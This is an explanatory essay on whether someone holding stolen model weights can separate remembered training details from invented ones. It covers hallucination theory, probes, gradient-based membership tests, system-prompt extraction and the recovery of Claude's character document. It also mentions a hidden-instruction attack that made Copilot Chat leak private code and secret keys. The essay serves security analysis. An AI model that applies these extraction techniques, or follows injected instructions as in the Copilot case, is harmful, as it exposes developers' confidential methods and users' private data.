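# Telling Recalled Training Recipes from Invented Ones in a Stolen AI Model

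## What a stolen model can say about how its developer trains models

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its abilities are stored in its *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, inspect and alter the model without the developer's help, so the usual worry about theft is that the thief gets a capable model without paying to build one.

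A less obvious worry is that a stolen model may have learned how its developer works. If a developer trains a model on internal code, design documents and experiment logs, some of the developer's methods may end up in the weights, and a thief could try to extract them by asking the model questions. The answers might be right, but they might also be invented, since language models readily produce specific, plausible and false details in the same tone as true ones. No published experiment has tested on a stolen research model whether a thief could tell the difference. Nearly all the evidence comes from public models and concerns other material, such as trivia questions and books, so applying it to this case requires some care.

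A *recipe* is the set of choices a developer made in training a model. It includes the mixture of training data, the architecture, the order of the training stages, and what the team tried and dropped. It also includes the *hyperparameters*, the settings that engineers choose before training and the model does not learn from data. Examples are the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each update.

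### What the files show without any questions

Anyone who has the files can read part of the recipe from them. A weight file is a list of named tables of numbers, and the dimensions of the tables show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many tokens its vocabulary holds. If the model is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, the file also shows the number of sub-networks. Counting the entries in the tables gives the number of parameters, or weights. A thief needs most of this information to run the model, and a configuration file that lists it usually comes with the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the general point, in a footnote to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, that a copy of the weights can expose some of the methods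 that produced them.

Other parts of the training recipe, such as the learning rate, the number of training tokens and the failed attempts, are not recorded in the finished weights. A checkpoint that engineers saved partway through training may include a step counter and some optimizer settings, but the copy that serves users normally does not. A thief has to question the model about these details or work them out some other way.

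### Why a recipe can be worth more than a model

RAND uses the term *algorithmic insight* for what a developer would want to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define it as a novel technique, method or design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance in efficiency or performance. They sort insights into three stages: before and during the main training, after it, and when the finished model runs. The definition excludes weights and raw datasets. It also excludes public knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard method for computing updates, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. A training recipe belongs mostly to the first two stages.

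They argue that stolen weights are useful at once, without further research, but give the thief only one model, while an insight can go into every model the thief builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have gained no working model, but could have made each later model markedly more usable. The stakes are large because methods improve quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

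This holds for some insights and for thieves with the computing power and talent to use them. The argument also rests on examples. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to measure the damage from any particular theft, and the recipe in their report that would save hundreds of millions of dollars in computing belongs to a fictional company. A single learning rate is worth far less than the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, was before Google published it. The threat becomes serious if a thief can collect many details that fit together.

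### How internal work gets into a model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include coding assistants among the 44 routes by which they think insights could escape. When a company trains an assistant on its whole codebase, or lets the assistant search it, the assistant's suggestions can reveal a restricted method to an employee who has no access to the repository the method came from.

The warning is reasonable, but the two incidents cited for it support it only indirectly. In 2025, researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat pull source code and secret keys out of private repositories, which is a failure of search and access control. In 2021, researchers got code-completion tools to suggest insecure code by planting files in their training data, which shows that training files can steer suggestions. Neither case involves an assistant reproducing a confidential training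 method from its weights.

What a thief gets from a stolen model depends on whether the model was trained on the developer's documents or only searched them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic gave an instance of its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code so that it could review a draft company report. This kind of access does not change the weights. The documents stay on the developer's servers, and someone who copied only the model would get none of them. Training, however, puts information into the weights. One of RAND's suggested safeguards is to review any use of sensitive documents as training data and to keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the documents. That helps against a curious employee or an outside customer, but a thief who takes the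 weights outside that boundary also takes any information they hold.

Companies train models on their own work, and Google has described the practice in most detail. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) presents Gemini for Google, a version of the company's Gemini model for its own engineers. The team took a copy of Gemini before the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text, and continued training it on a mixture that included about a trillion tokens of internal material. This material included code and its change history, reviewers' comments, design documents, an internal question-and-answer site, production logs, and timelines of what developers searched for and opened. Later the team added examples from employees' logged conversations with internal chatbots.

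The format of the data affects what such a model could store. For examples built from code edits, Kini and colleagues scored the model only on the tokens that an engineer had modified. The model would then learn to predict a learning rate that the engineer changed, while an unchanged value a few lines away would serve only as context, unless the same file also entered the corpus as ordinary code.

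Customising a model this way has a clear commercial purpose. In a blind comparison across 29,000 Google developers, the customised model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn than standard Gemini, and the code that developers accepted from it was about 17% more likely to survive into the final submission. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) describes a similar, earlier effort at Meta, which fine-tuned its CodeCompose assistant on its internal code repository, partly because much knowledge of its libraries and processes existed only in the code or in a few developers' heads.

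Neither case extends to training recipes. Kini and colleagues do not list Gemini's training code or experiment logs as part of their corpus. The logs they describe record production services, developers' editing sessions and conversations with internal tools.

Much less is public about the frontier laboratories' general-purpose models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists datasets that Google acquires or generates through its business "or directly from its workforce" as part of the training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure that European law requires, repeats the wording, which could cover research documents but could just as well mean sample answers that employees wrote on request. OpenAI's equivalent summary for GPT-6 Astra names the web archive Common Crawl but describes its other public datasets only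 by kind. The news site PYMNTS reports that Anthropic also discloses general categories without naming datasets. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such European summaries, found that vagueness and missing information were common.

Internal material can also end up in training data by accident. According to The Next Web's account of the Mythos 5 review, a mechanism for keeping data out of Anthropic's training had failed repeatedly, and some of the company's tests of its models had leaked into the training data. A filter that misses tests may also miss internal files that describe training recipes.

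Outsiders do not know whether any frontier laboratory has trained a model on its own training code and experiment logs, and none of this settles the question. A developer that wants its models to help with AI research has an obvious motive to do so, and the case for taking the threat seriously rests more on that motive than on any disclosure.

Even if a laboratory does so, timing limits what the model could have stored. The records of a training run are written during the run, so the data prepared for it cannot contain them. Google DeepMind lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, which it released that November. Unless a developer adds newer documents late in training, the training information a model stores would concern earlier models, smaller experiments and perhaps the plans for its own run.

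### Four origins for the same answer

In a hypothetical example, a thief asks the stolen model about one of the developer's training runs and gets the answer that the run used a peak learning rate of 3e-4 and 15 trillion training tokens, and that it diverged once. The rate 3e-4 means 0.0003, and it is a peak because engineers usually raise the rate at the start of a run and lower it later. A run diverges when the model's prediction error rises sharply instead of falling, and engineers then typically go back to an earlier checkpoint.

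Each part of this answer could have one of four origins. In *recall*, the model reproduces a detail that its weights stored from the training data. In *inference*, it derives the detail from general knowledge, and the detail may be right even though the weights never stored it. In *confabulation*, it produces a specific, plausible detail that it neither stored nor soundly derived. A *planted claim* is a false detail that the developer deliberately trained into the model.

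| Part of the answer | Recall | Inference | Confabulation | Planted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate of 3e-4 | A configuration file in the training data set this value | Published recipes often use rates of this order | The number is familiar and fits the sentence | The developer trained in 3e-4, but the run used another rate |
| 15 trillion tokens | A design document gave the total | A published rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives this total for 750 billion parameters | Reports on unrelated models have made such totals sound normal | Fake planning documents gave this total |
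| Diverged once | An engineer's log recorded the restart | Large runs often hit trouble, so one incident is a fair guess | A single mishap makes a believable story | A fake incident report described a failure that never happened |

Details in the same answer can have different origins. In one fluent sentence, the model might recall the token count, fill in a typical learning rate and make up the divergence. It might also recall a real number and attach it to the wrong run.

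A correct answer does not reveal its origin either. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of what language models memorise, that a correct answer to a factual question could come from memory, reasoning or a lucky hallucination. They describe a cleaner test, which is to train a second model on the same data without the relevant record and see whether it still produces the detail. If the original model gives 15 trillion and the second one cannot, the record was the source. The test defines recall well, but a thief cannot run it, because it requires the developer's training data and a second training run.

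Hartmann and colleagues note that a model is unlikely to produce a social security number or a long passage of text by invention or reasoning, so a correct one was probably memorised. A nine-digit number has up to a billion possible values. Learning rates come from a short list of round numbers, and whether a training run diverged is close to a yes-or-no question, so a correct answer about either proves very little. A blank answer also proves little, because the weights may hold information that the questioner's prompts fail to bring out. Hartmann and colleagues' 2023 survey lists the leaking of secret ideas among the risks of memorisation, but at the time they knew of no work devoted to how models memorise ideas and algorithms.

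### "Was this remembered?" and "does this work?"

A thief who gets the answer "about 3e-4" can ask whether the model recalled it and whether it works. A detail can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

A learning rate that the model made up may still work well enough for a rival to train with. Even a rate that the model recalls accurately from a configuration file may not help the rival, because the file may belong to an experiment that the team abandoned, or the rate may suit only the batch size and architecture that the developer paired it with. A planted claim is harder to deal with, since the weights do store it and a test for memory may accept it.

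A rival laboratory wants a better model, so it cares whether a training detail from the stolen model works, and it can find out, at some cost, by training a model of its own. An intelligence service that wants to know how far the developer has got needs to know what the developer actually did, and the fact that a learning rate works is almost no evidence that the developer used it.

The parts of the answer also differ in how easily a thief could test them. A thief can try a learning rate of 3e-4 on a small model. Training on 15 trillion tokens is possible in principle, but requires a very large budget. No experiment on the thief's own machines could confirm "diverged once", because it is a claim about the developer's history. Yet a record of what went wrong, and what the team dropped as a result, could spare a rival the expense of repeating the mistake.

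## The case that invented answers protect the recipe

A developer might hope that a stolen model's account of its training would be of little use, because the thief could not tell the true details from the invented ones. Most details of a training run appear in very few documents, often just one, and language models tend to make up details that their training data rarely states. The invented details also look right, because published papers have narrowed the range of plausible recipes. An invented learning rate, for example, will usually be one that some real team has used. If this all holds, the thief gets a long list of believable settings and cannot tell from the wording which ones are real.

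Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of how plausible such inventions can be. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave wrong titles that would have suited a dissertation in machine learning, so a reader who knew only Kalai's field could not have rejected any of them on sight. ChatGPT also named the correct university and was off by only one year on the date.

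Kalai and colleagues study *hallucination*, a language model's production of plausible falsehoods, in general. Neither they nor the other researchers who developed the theory argue that hallucination protects anyone against theft. Applying their results to a stolen model is an extrapolation, and parts of it fail.

### Estimating what the training data leaves out

The theory starts from a distinction in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). A *systematic* fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follows from rules that a model can learn. An *arbitrary* fact, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, can't be worked out from anything else in the data. Training records contain both kinds. A model can calculate the number of tokens in each update if it has the number of text sequences in the batch and their length. But the step at which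 a particular run diverged is arbitrary, so a model that never saw it can only guess.

No corpus contains every arbitrary fact, but statisticians can estimate how much is missing. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, relies on *singletons*, the facts that appear exactly once. Removing a random statement from a collection eliminates the fact it states only if that fact is a singleton. The share of statements that express singletons therefore estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will express a new fact.

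Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer's records contain a million statements about past training runs. Of these, 200,000 each give a detail that occurs nowhere else, and the other 800,000 repeat 100,000 details eight times each. The singleton share is 20% of statements, even though two thirds of the distinct details are singletons. If the same engineers kept writing, about one in five of their new statements would give a detail not yet in the records.

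*Calibration* links missing facts to false ones. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the facts in a model's output. If the model is calibrated, the facts it states with a given probability occur about that often in real text. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, which pushes models towards calibration.

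In the hypothetical case, a calibrated model has to leave about 20% of its probability for details it has not seen, since that is how often real statements contain them. It has no means of telling which unseen details are true, and the false candidates vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for any learning algorithm and with a probability of at least 99%,

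hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false claims) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes documents without errors, drawn independently, with at most one fact each, and a model that writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala expect real conditions to produce more hallucination than this. They also assume that all unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true, and training recipes fit that assumption badly.

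### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They compare writing true statements with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid: given a statement, decide whether it is valid or an error. Half of the test items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. The two error rates are then related by

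writing error rate ≥ 2 × Is-It-Valid error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

The factor of two comes from how the test counts mistakes. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. A valid statement that the classifier wrongly rejects counts for half its real frequency, because errors make up half of the test. A calibrated model places about as much probability below the threshold as real text does. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

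With an arbitrary fact that the data never gave, the classifier can do no better than chance. The proof treats the true answer as if someone had drawn it at random after training ended, which is legitimate because nothing in the model depends on it. The classifier is then wrong half the time on such questions, and doubling this gives an error rate about equal to the share of unseen answers. The singleton share s estimates that share, so, again with a probability of at least 99%,

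error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has and N is the number of training examples.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections are small here. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so 2/W is about half a percentage point, and the next term is about 1.5 points with 100 million training examples. That leaves roughly 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. For the hypothetical log of a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, and for a log of ten thousand it falls to zero. These minimums are lower because the proof's bound is loose, and 20% remains a reasonable estimate for a calibrated model.

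The theorem uses the singletons only to estimate how much the data leaves out, and it does not show that a model gets the singletons themselves wrong. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues construct a calibrated model that stores every answer in its training data, including those that appeared once. It errs only on questions the data never answered, yet its error rate is still close to the singleton share.

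A detail that an engineer wrote down once may therefore be quite safe from a thief who has the weights. The theory predicts invention most strongly for details that nobody had recorded when the developer prepared the training data, such as the events of the model's own final training run. A thief would probably want to know about those events most.

### Experiments that varied the repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which choose each word using only the word before it, and trained each model on 10,000 statements from a film database. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose roughly in a straight line from about 0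 to about 50%.

Next they fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on synthetic biographies with attributes such as birth date, college and employer. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when the share was lower.

To test calibration separately, they kept the singleton share at 27.65% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of the smallest T5 model. The repetition made the model overconfident about those examples. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, repetition reduced hallucination by 8 to 10% when it came early in training but increased it when it came late.

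These experiments support the direction of the theory more than its exact numbers. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship's strength varied with the model and the data. Their models are tiny by current standards, and biographies built from templates are tidier than engineering records. They also measured unprompted writing separately from direct questions, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A thief would mostly ask direct questions.

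### What limited memory adds

The singleton theorem does not explain why a model would fail on facts it has seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation based on limited memory. They consider a model that has to judge which claims belong to a list of random facts but lacks the capacity to store the list exactly. They prove that, under the standard measure of prediction error, the most efficient solution is to give high confidence to every true fact and the same high confidence to some false claims. This holds even when the training data is perfect and the model is free to treat everything it has not seen as false.

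Their theorem also gives the minimum memory needed to limit such mistakes. A model that accepts all the true claims and a fraction ε of the false ones needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That is about 10 bits to limit false acceptances to one in a thousand, and about 20 bits for one in a million. Even small fractions matter because there are so many false claims. If a model has stored 100,000 training details and there are 100 million plausible false ones, accepting one in a thousand of the false ones means accepting 100,000 falsehoods, as many as there are true details.

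Guo and Li observed this tendency in small transformers they trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models they fine-tuned on synthetic identifiers and real book numbers.

This result is the best support for the protective argument because it concerns how hard the falsehoods are to detect as well as how often they occur. A thief who accepts only answers above some confidence score faces the same trade-off between memory and error. With the memory fixed, a cutoff strict enough to remove nearly all the falsehoods also removes true details.

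The result applies to facts without a pattern and a model with too little memory for them. Guo and Li note that further fine-tuning on such facts tends to increase the memory a model uses for them. A developer that trained heavily on its internal documents, as Google did for its own engineers, might therefore weaken this protection.

### Why later training can reward a guess

Companies normally put a base model through *post-training*, which uses human ratings, worked examples and reinforcement learning to shape its answers. This can reduce both hallucination and calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bounds that depend on calibration weaken as miscalibration grows.

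Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They measure how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that a model that gives such statements any probability will very likely hallucinate. Suppose a model puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements, of which at most one in a thousand is true. Their bound then gives a hallucination rate of at least 9.8%, with 95% confidence. More training data does not remove the effect as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements, although they suggest that feedback on its outputs might reduce it. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that nothing distinguishes the unseen truths from the unseen falsehoods.

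OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, argues that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can still decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a learning rate expects 0.3 points for stating it and none for abstaining, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost three points, the expected score for the same guess would be 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, and the model would do better to abstain. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

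Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scores shape how models answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

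Kalai and colleagues also gave these questions to four frontier models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some runs, the prompt included the scoring rule. When that rule deducted the equivalent of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

Grading of this kind also favours precise answers over vague ones. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and the equivalent for a training run would be "3e-4" instead of "probably between 1e-4 and 1e-3". A thief who got the vaguer answer would have reason to suspect that the model had not stored the number. But this part of the protection depends on a fault that developers are trying to fix. A model that reliably indicated when it lacked an answer would be more useful to both its customers and a thief.

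### Where the argument weakens

An error rate of 20% would not protect much, because four in five answers would still be correct. That rate is an average over questions mixed in the same proportions as the training data. A thief would get more wrong answers by asking mainly about unrecorded events, and probably fewer by asking about the developer's standard practices.

Standard practices are the details most likely to appear many times. An engineer may set a learning rate in a configuration file, explain it in a design document, defend it in a code review and quote it in a message. The internal material Google used for its engineers' model included several of these document types, so one setting could have appeared in it many times. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, but this leaves both a file and a report that discusses it.

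Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to produce hallucinations about facts that appear more than once in the training data. The same reasoning explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. A stolen model would then be most likely to recall details such as a successful setting that the team reused, and least likely to recall details such as the record of a minor failed experiment.

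However, a model can fail to recall information that its training data repeats. Authors and publishers list books and articles in many places, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Limited memory could also lead a model to invent training details that appear several times.

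The bounds are also weaker when a question has few plausible answers, because a guess is then more likely to be right. If there are ten plausible learning rates, W is 9 and the correction 2/W is 22 percentage points, which cancels a singleton share of 20%. When the question is whether a run diverged, there is only one wrong answer and the correction is 200 points. A model that picks evenly among ten learning rates is correct one time in ten. If some of the ten are more common in published work, a model that has learned this from the literature will make guesses that are both more believable and more often correct.

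Invented answers should protect exact quantities and whole combinations better than single round numbers. Eight independent settings with ten plausible values each have 100 million combinations, so a model that guessed all eight would almost never get the full set right. But real settings depend on each other. The best learning rate, for example, depends on the batch size and model size, so a model that has learned such relationships can infer some settings from others.

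*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theory to facts that are partly predictable. Between claims that the data settles and claims that are no better than noise, it places a *frontier* of claims that the data makes more likely but doesn't prove. If each frontier claim has an even chance of being true, a model that writes them should produce about one correct new statement for every false one.

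They tested this by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. The test materials entered a public database after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models found more of the correct formulas when a larger share of the training examples came from chemical systems, or sets of elements, that appeared only once. In a separate test on held-out materials from the same period as the training data, correct and false new formulas both became more common as that share rose.

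No one has run the equivalent test on training recipes. If recipes behave similarly, a varied collection of one-off experiments would lead a model to invent more settings and also to infer more of them correctly.

The largest gap in the argument is that most of these bounds concern how often a model invents answers, not whether anyone could tell. Kalai and Vempala themselves cite studies that identify hallucinations from a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. The calibrated model in the *Nature* supplement reserves the same probability for "I don't know" whether or not it has stored an answer. It puts the rest on the stored answer if it has one and otherwise spreads it evenly over every candidate, so a guessed birthday gets 1/365 as much probability as a stored one. Its error rate is about as high as the theorem requires, but a thief with the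 weights could read these probabilities and immediately separate its stored answers from its guesses. In Guo and Li's model, by contrast, some false claims get exactly the same confidence as the true ones. Both models are idealised, and only experiments can show which one a real language model resembles more closely.

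## The case that a thief can sort memory from invention, or need not

Invented answers may protect a developer less against a thief who has the weights than against a customer of a commercial chatbot, who sees a limited number of answers and little else. The thief can ask one question thousands of times, read the probability of every token and measure the model's internal activity as it answers, which may be enough to tell stored details from guesses. The thief may not need to tell them apart, though, because someone who wants to build better models can try each detail and keep the ones that work.

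### What the weights add

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a user sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its token probabilities. With white-box access, the user can train the model further and see its weights, its *activations* (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) and its *gradients* (which show how training on a given text would change each weight). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares a black-box user to someone who can only crash-test a car, and a holder of the weights to someone who can also inspect every part of it.

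The 2024 paper on audits adds a category called outside-the-box access, meaning access to information about how the developer built the system, such as training and testing documentation. A thief who copied only the weights has full white-box access but no outside-the-box access. They can measure almost anything about an answer but can't check it against the developer's records.

The thief's simplest advantage is being able to repeat questions freely. A company that sells access to a model can limit, log and block a customer's questions, but it can't do this to someone running a private copy. Even so, some details may never appear however often the thief asks. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess.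 The team drew 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all 1,000 were wrong.

A thief with the weights can calculate the probability of any answer they can think of, without waiting for the model to produce it. If there are ten plausible learning rates, the thief can compare the probabilities the model gives them. Outsiders can sometimes do a little of this. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some providers return probabilities for the top few tokens at each step, but the number varies and may be very small.

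A model's activations may be a better guide to whether an answer is correct than its token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether an answer is correct. They paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question and counted how often each scoring method ranked the correct one higher. The probe did better than the best method based on token probabilities in all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

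For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add the correct answer to the list of candidates themselves. A thief could do the same for learning rates, because published work supplies the candidates, but not for a technique that nobody outside the developer has thought of.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, doubt that probes add much. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a test scores a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference between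 the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89. Correcting the model's bias towards "yes" with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

This task tested logic, with the premises in the prompt, so it does not overturn a result about stored facts. The disagreement also matters less to a thief than to a researcher, because someone with the weights can read both the activations and the output scores. The thief has more reason to worry about ordinary question answering, where Villuri and colleagues found that ten visible features of the answer text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A probe may therefore learn what correct answers tend to look like. Such a probe would help little with learning rates, because invented ones look like real ones.

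Gradients offer another clue, because text that a model has already learned usually calls for smaller changes to the weights. A small gradient therefore suggests that the text was in the training data. In *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), tests that used gradients from the weights identified the training texts of pretrained models better than the strongest tests available without the weights. The difference was clearest at low *false-positive rates*, meaning when a test wrongly accepted only a small share of the texts that were not in the training data. The size of the gradient alone may not be enough. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), it improved overall performance but brought no gain at low false-positive rates, where a thief sorting a few real details from many invented ones would need it. Both tests also start from a complete text, so the thief would have to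 supply something close to the sentence or file that the engineer wrote.

A thief who took several versions of a model could compare them. The *Diff Mining* method finds tokens that a fine-tuned model makes more probable than its base model does, which reveal what the fine-tuning was for. The method requires both models and shows the general aim of the training more readily than the training settings.

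The more sensitive measurements require training examples with known answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 questions with known answers, and the best gradient tests needed some texts known to be in the training data. A thief could use facts that the developer has published about its older models. But those facts also appear in papers and on public websites, so the model has probably seen them far more often than a number from one internal file, and a test that works on them may fail on that number.

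### Extracted system prompts

The best experimental evidence that true extractions can be told from invented ones comes from research on *system prompts*, the instructions a company places before a user's message. Companies often keep these prompts secret, and a model asked to repeat its prompt may make one up. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested whether an outsider could tell which extracted prompts were genuine.

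They worked with 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama-2-chat and Vicuna. The secret prompts were 500 machine-written instructions, 200 opening messages from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 153 detailed role descriptions. For each prompt, they usually sent 105 differently worded requests. They had no access to weights or token probabilities.

The researchers chose among the replies by checking them for agreement, since invented prompts, unlike genuine ones, should differ from one reply to the next. They fine-tuned a small language model, DeBERTa, on 16,000 extractions of other prompts whose real text they knew. This classifier read each extraction alongside others of the same prompt and estimated how much of the secret text that extraction contained. The researchers took the extraction with the highest estimate as their final guess.

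When the classifier's confidence was at least 90%, its precision (the share of accepted guesses that were correct) was above 90% on all three prompt sets for every model shown except Alpaca-7B, where it was 80%. So an outsider who saw only text could tell with good accuracy when an extraction had succeeded. A thief with the weights could use the same method along with the model's probabilities.

This precision is partly due to how often extraction succeeded. If a guess counts as correct when it has at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order, the average success rate ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B to 95% for the largest Llama-2-chat model. Someone who accepted every guess from that Llama model would have been right 95% of the time without checking any of them.

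The reliability of the answers a test accepts depends on how many of the model's answers were correct to begin with. Suppose a test accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If 90 out of 100 answers are correct, it accepts 81 correct answers and one incorrect one, so about 99% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 20 out of 100 are correct, it accepts 18 correct answers and eight incorrect ones, and that figure falls to 69%. Nobody knows what share of a stolen model's statements about its training would be correct, and the share probably differs between standard practices and one-off experiments.

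A model can copy a system prompt from its context, but it can recall a training detail only if its weights have retained it. Agreement across repeated answers is also stronger evidence for a paragraph than for a familiar number. A model with a 90% chance of writing 3e-4 whenever someone asks for a learning rate will give that value ten times in a row about 35% of the time, whether or not the developer ever used it.

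Zhang and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, for which an Anthropic employee had posted a version of the system prompt. Their extraction was close to the posted text but lacked three of its sentences and added one. Extractions in several languages agreed with each other, so Zhang and colleagues thought it plausible that their text was right and that Anthropic had changed the prompt after the employee posted it. This explanation is reasonable, but the extractions could not confirm it.

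### The Claude character document

A case closer to recipe theft came in late 2025, when a user recovered a confidential training document from a model's weights by asking for it. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, describes how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a text of about 14,000 tokens on the character and values Anthropic wanted the model to have. The text was not part of the system prompt. Weiss knew that models often make up such documents, so he regenerated the answer ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* reports that other users obtained passages with identical wording.

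Agreement between copies of a text this long is strong evidence that the model memorised it. If a model were inventing the document and had a 99% chance of choosing the same token as before at every step, its chance of repeating all 14,000 tokens would be 0.99 to the power of 14,000, or about 1 in 10⁶¹. Ten nearly identical copies therefore require a model that is almost certain of nearly every token, as one would expect if it had memorised the text. This argument assumes that the model chooses its tokens with some randomness, as chatbots normally do. With the randomness turned off, a model gives the same answer every time, even when the answer is invented.

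Even so, Willison had seen the text earlier and chose not to report it until someone at Anthropic confirmed it. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, then wrote that the text was based on a real document the company had trained the model on. She added that the extractions were not always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

In January 2026 Anthropic released a full text, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) put its length at over 35,000 tokens. Two Anthropic employees said that the published text contained almost all of the recovered content, with many additions, and that Opus 4.5 had trained on an earlier version. The published text therefore confirms most of what Weiss recovered, but it cannot show exactly how accurate the recovery was, because where the two texts differ, the model may have made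 a mistake or Anthropic may have rewritten the passage.

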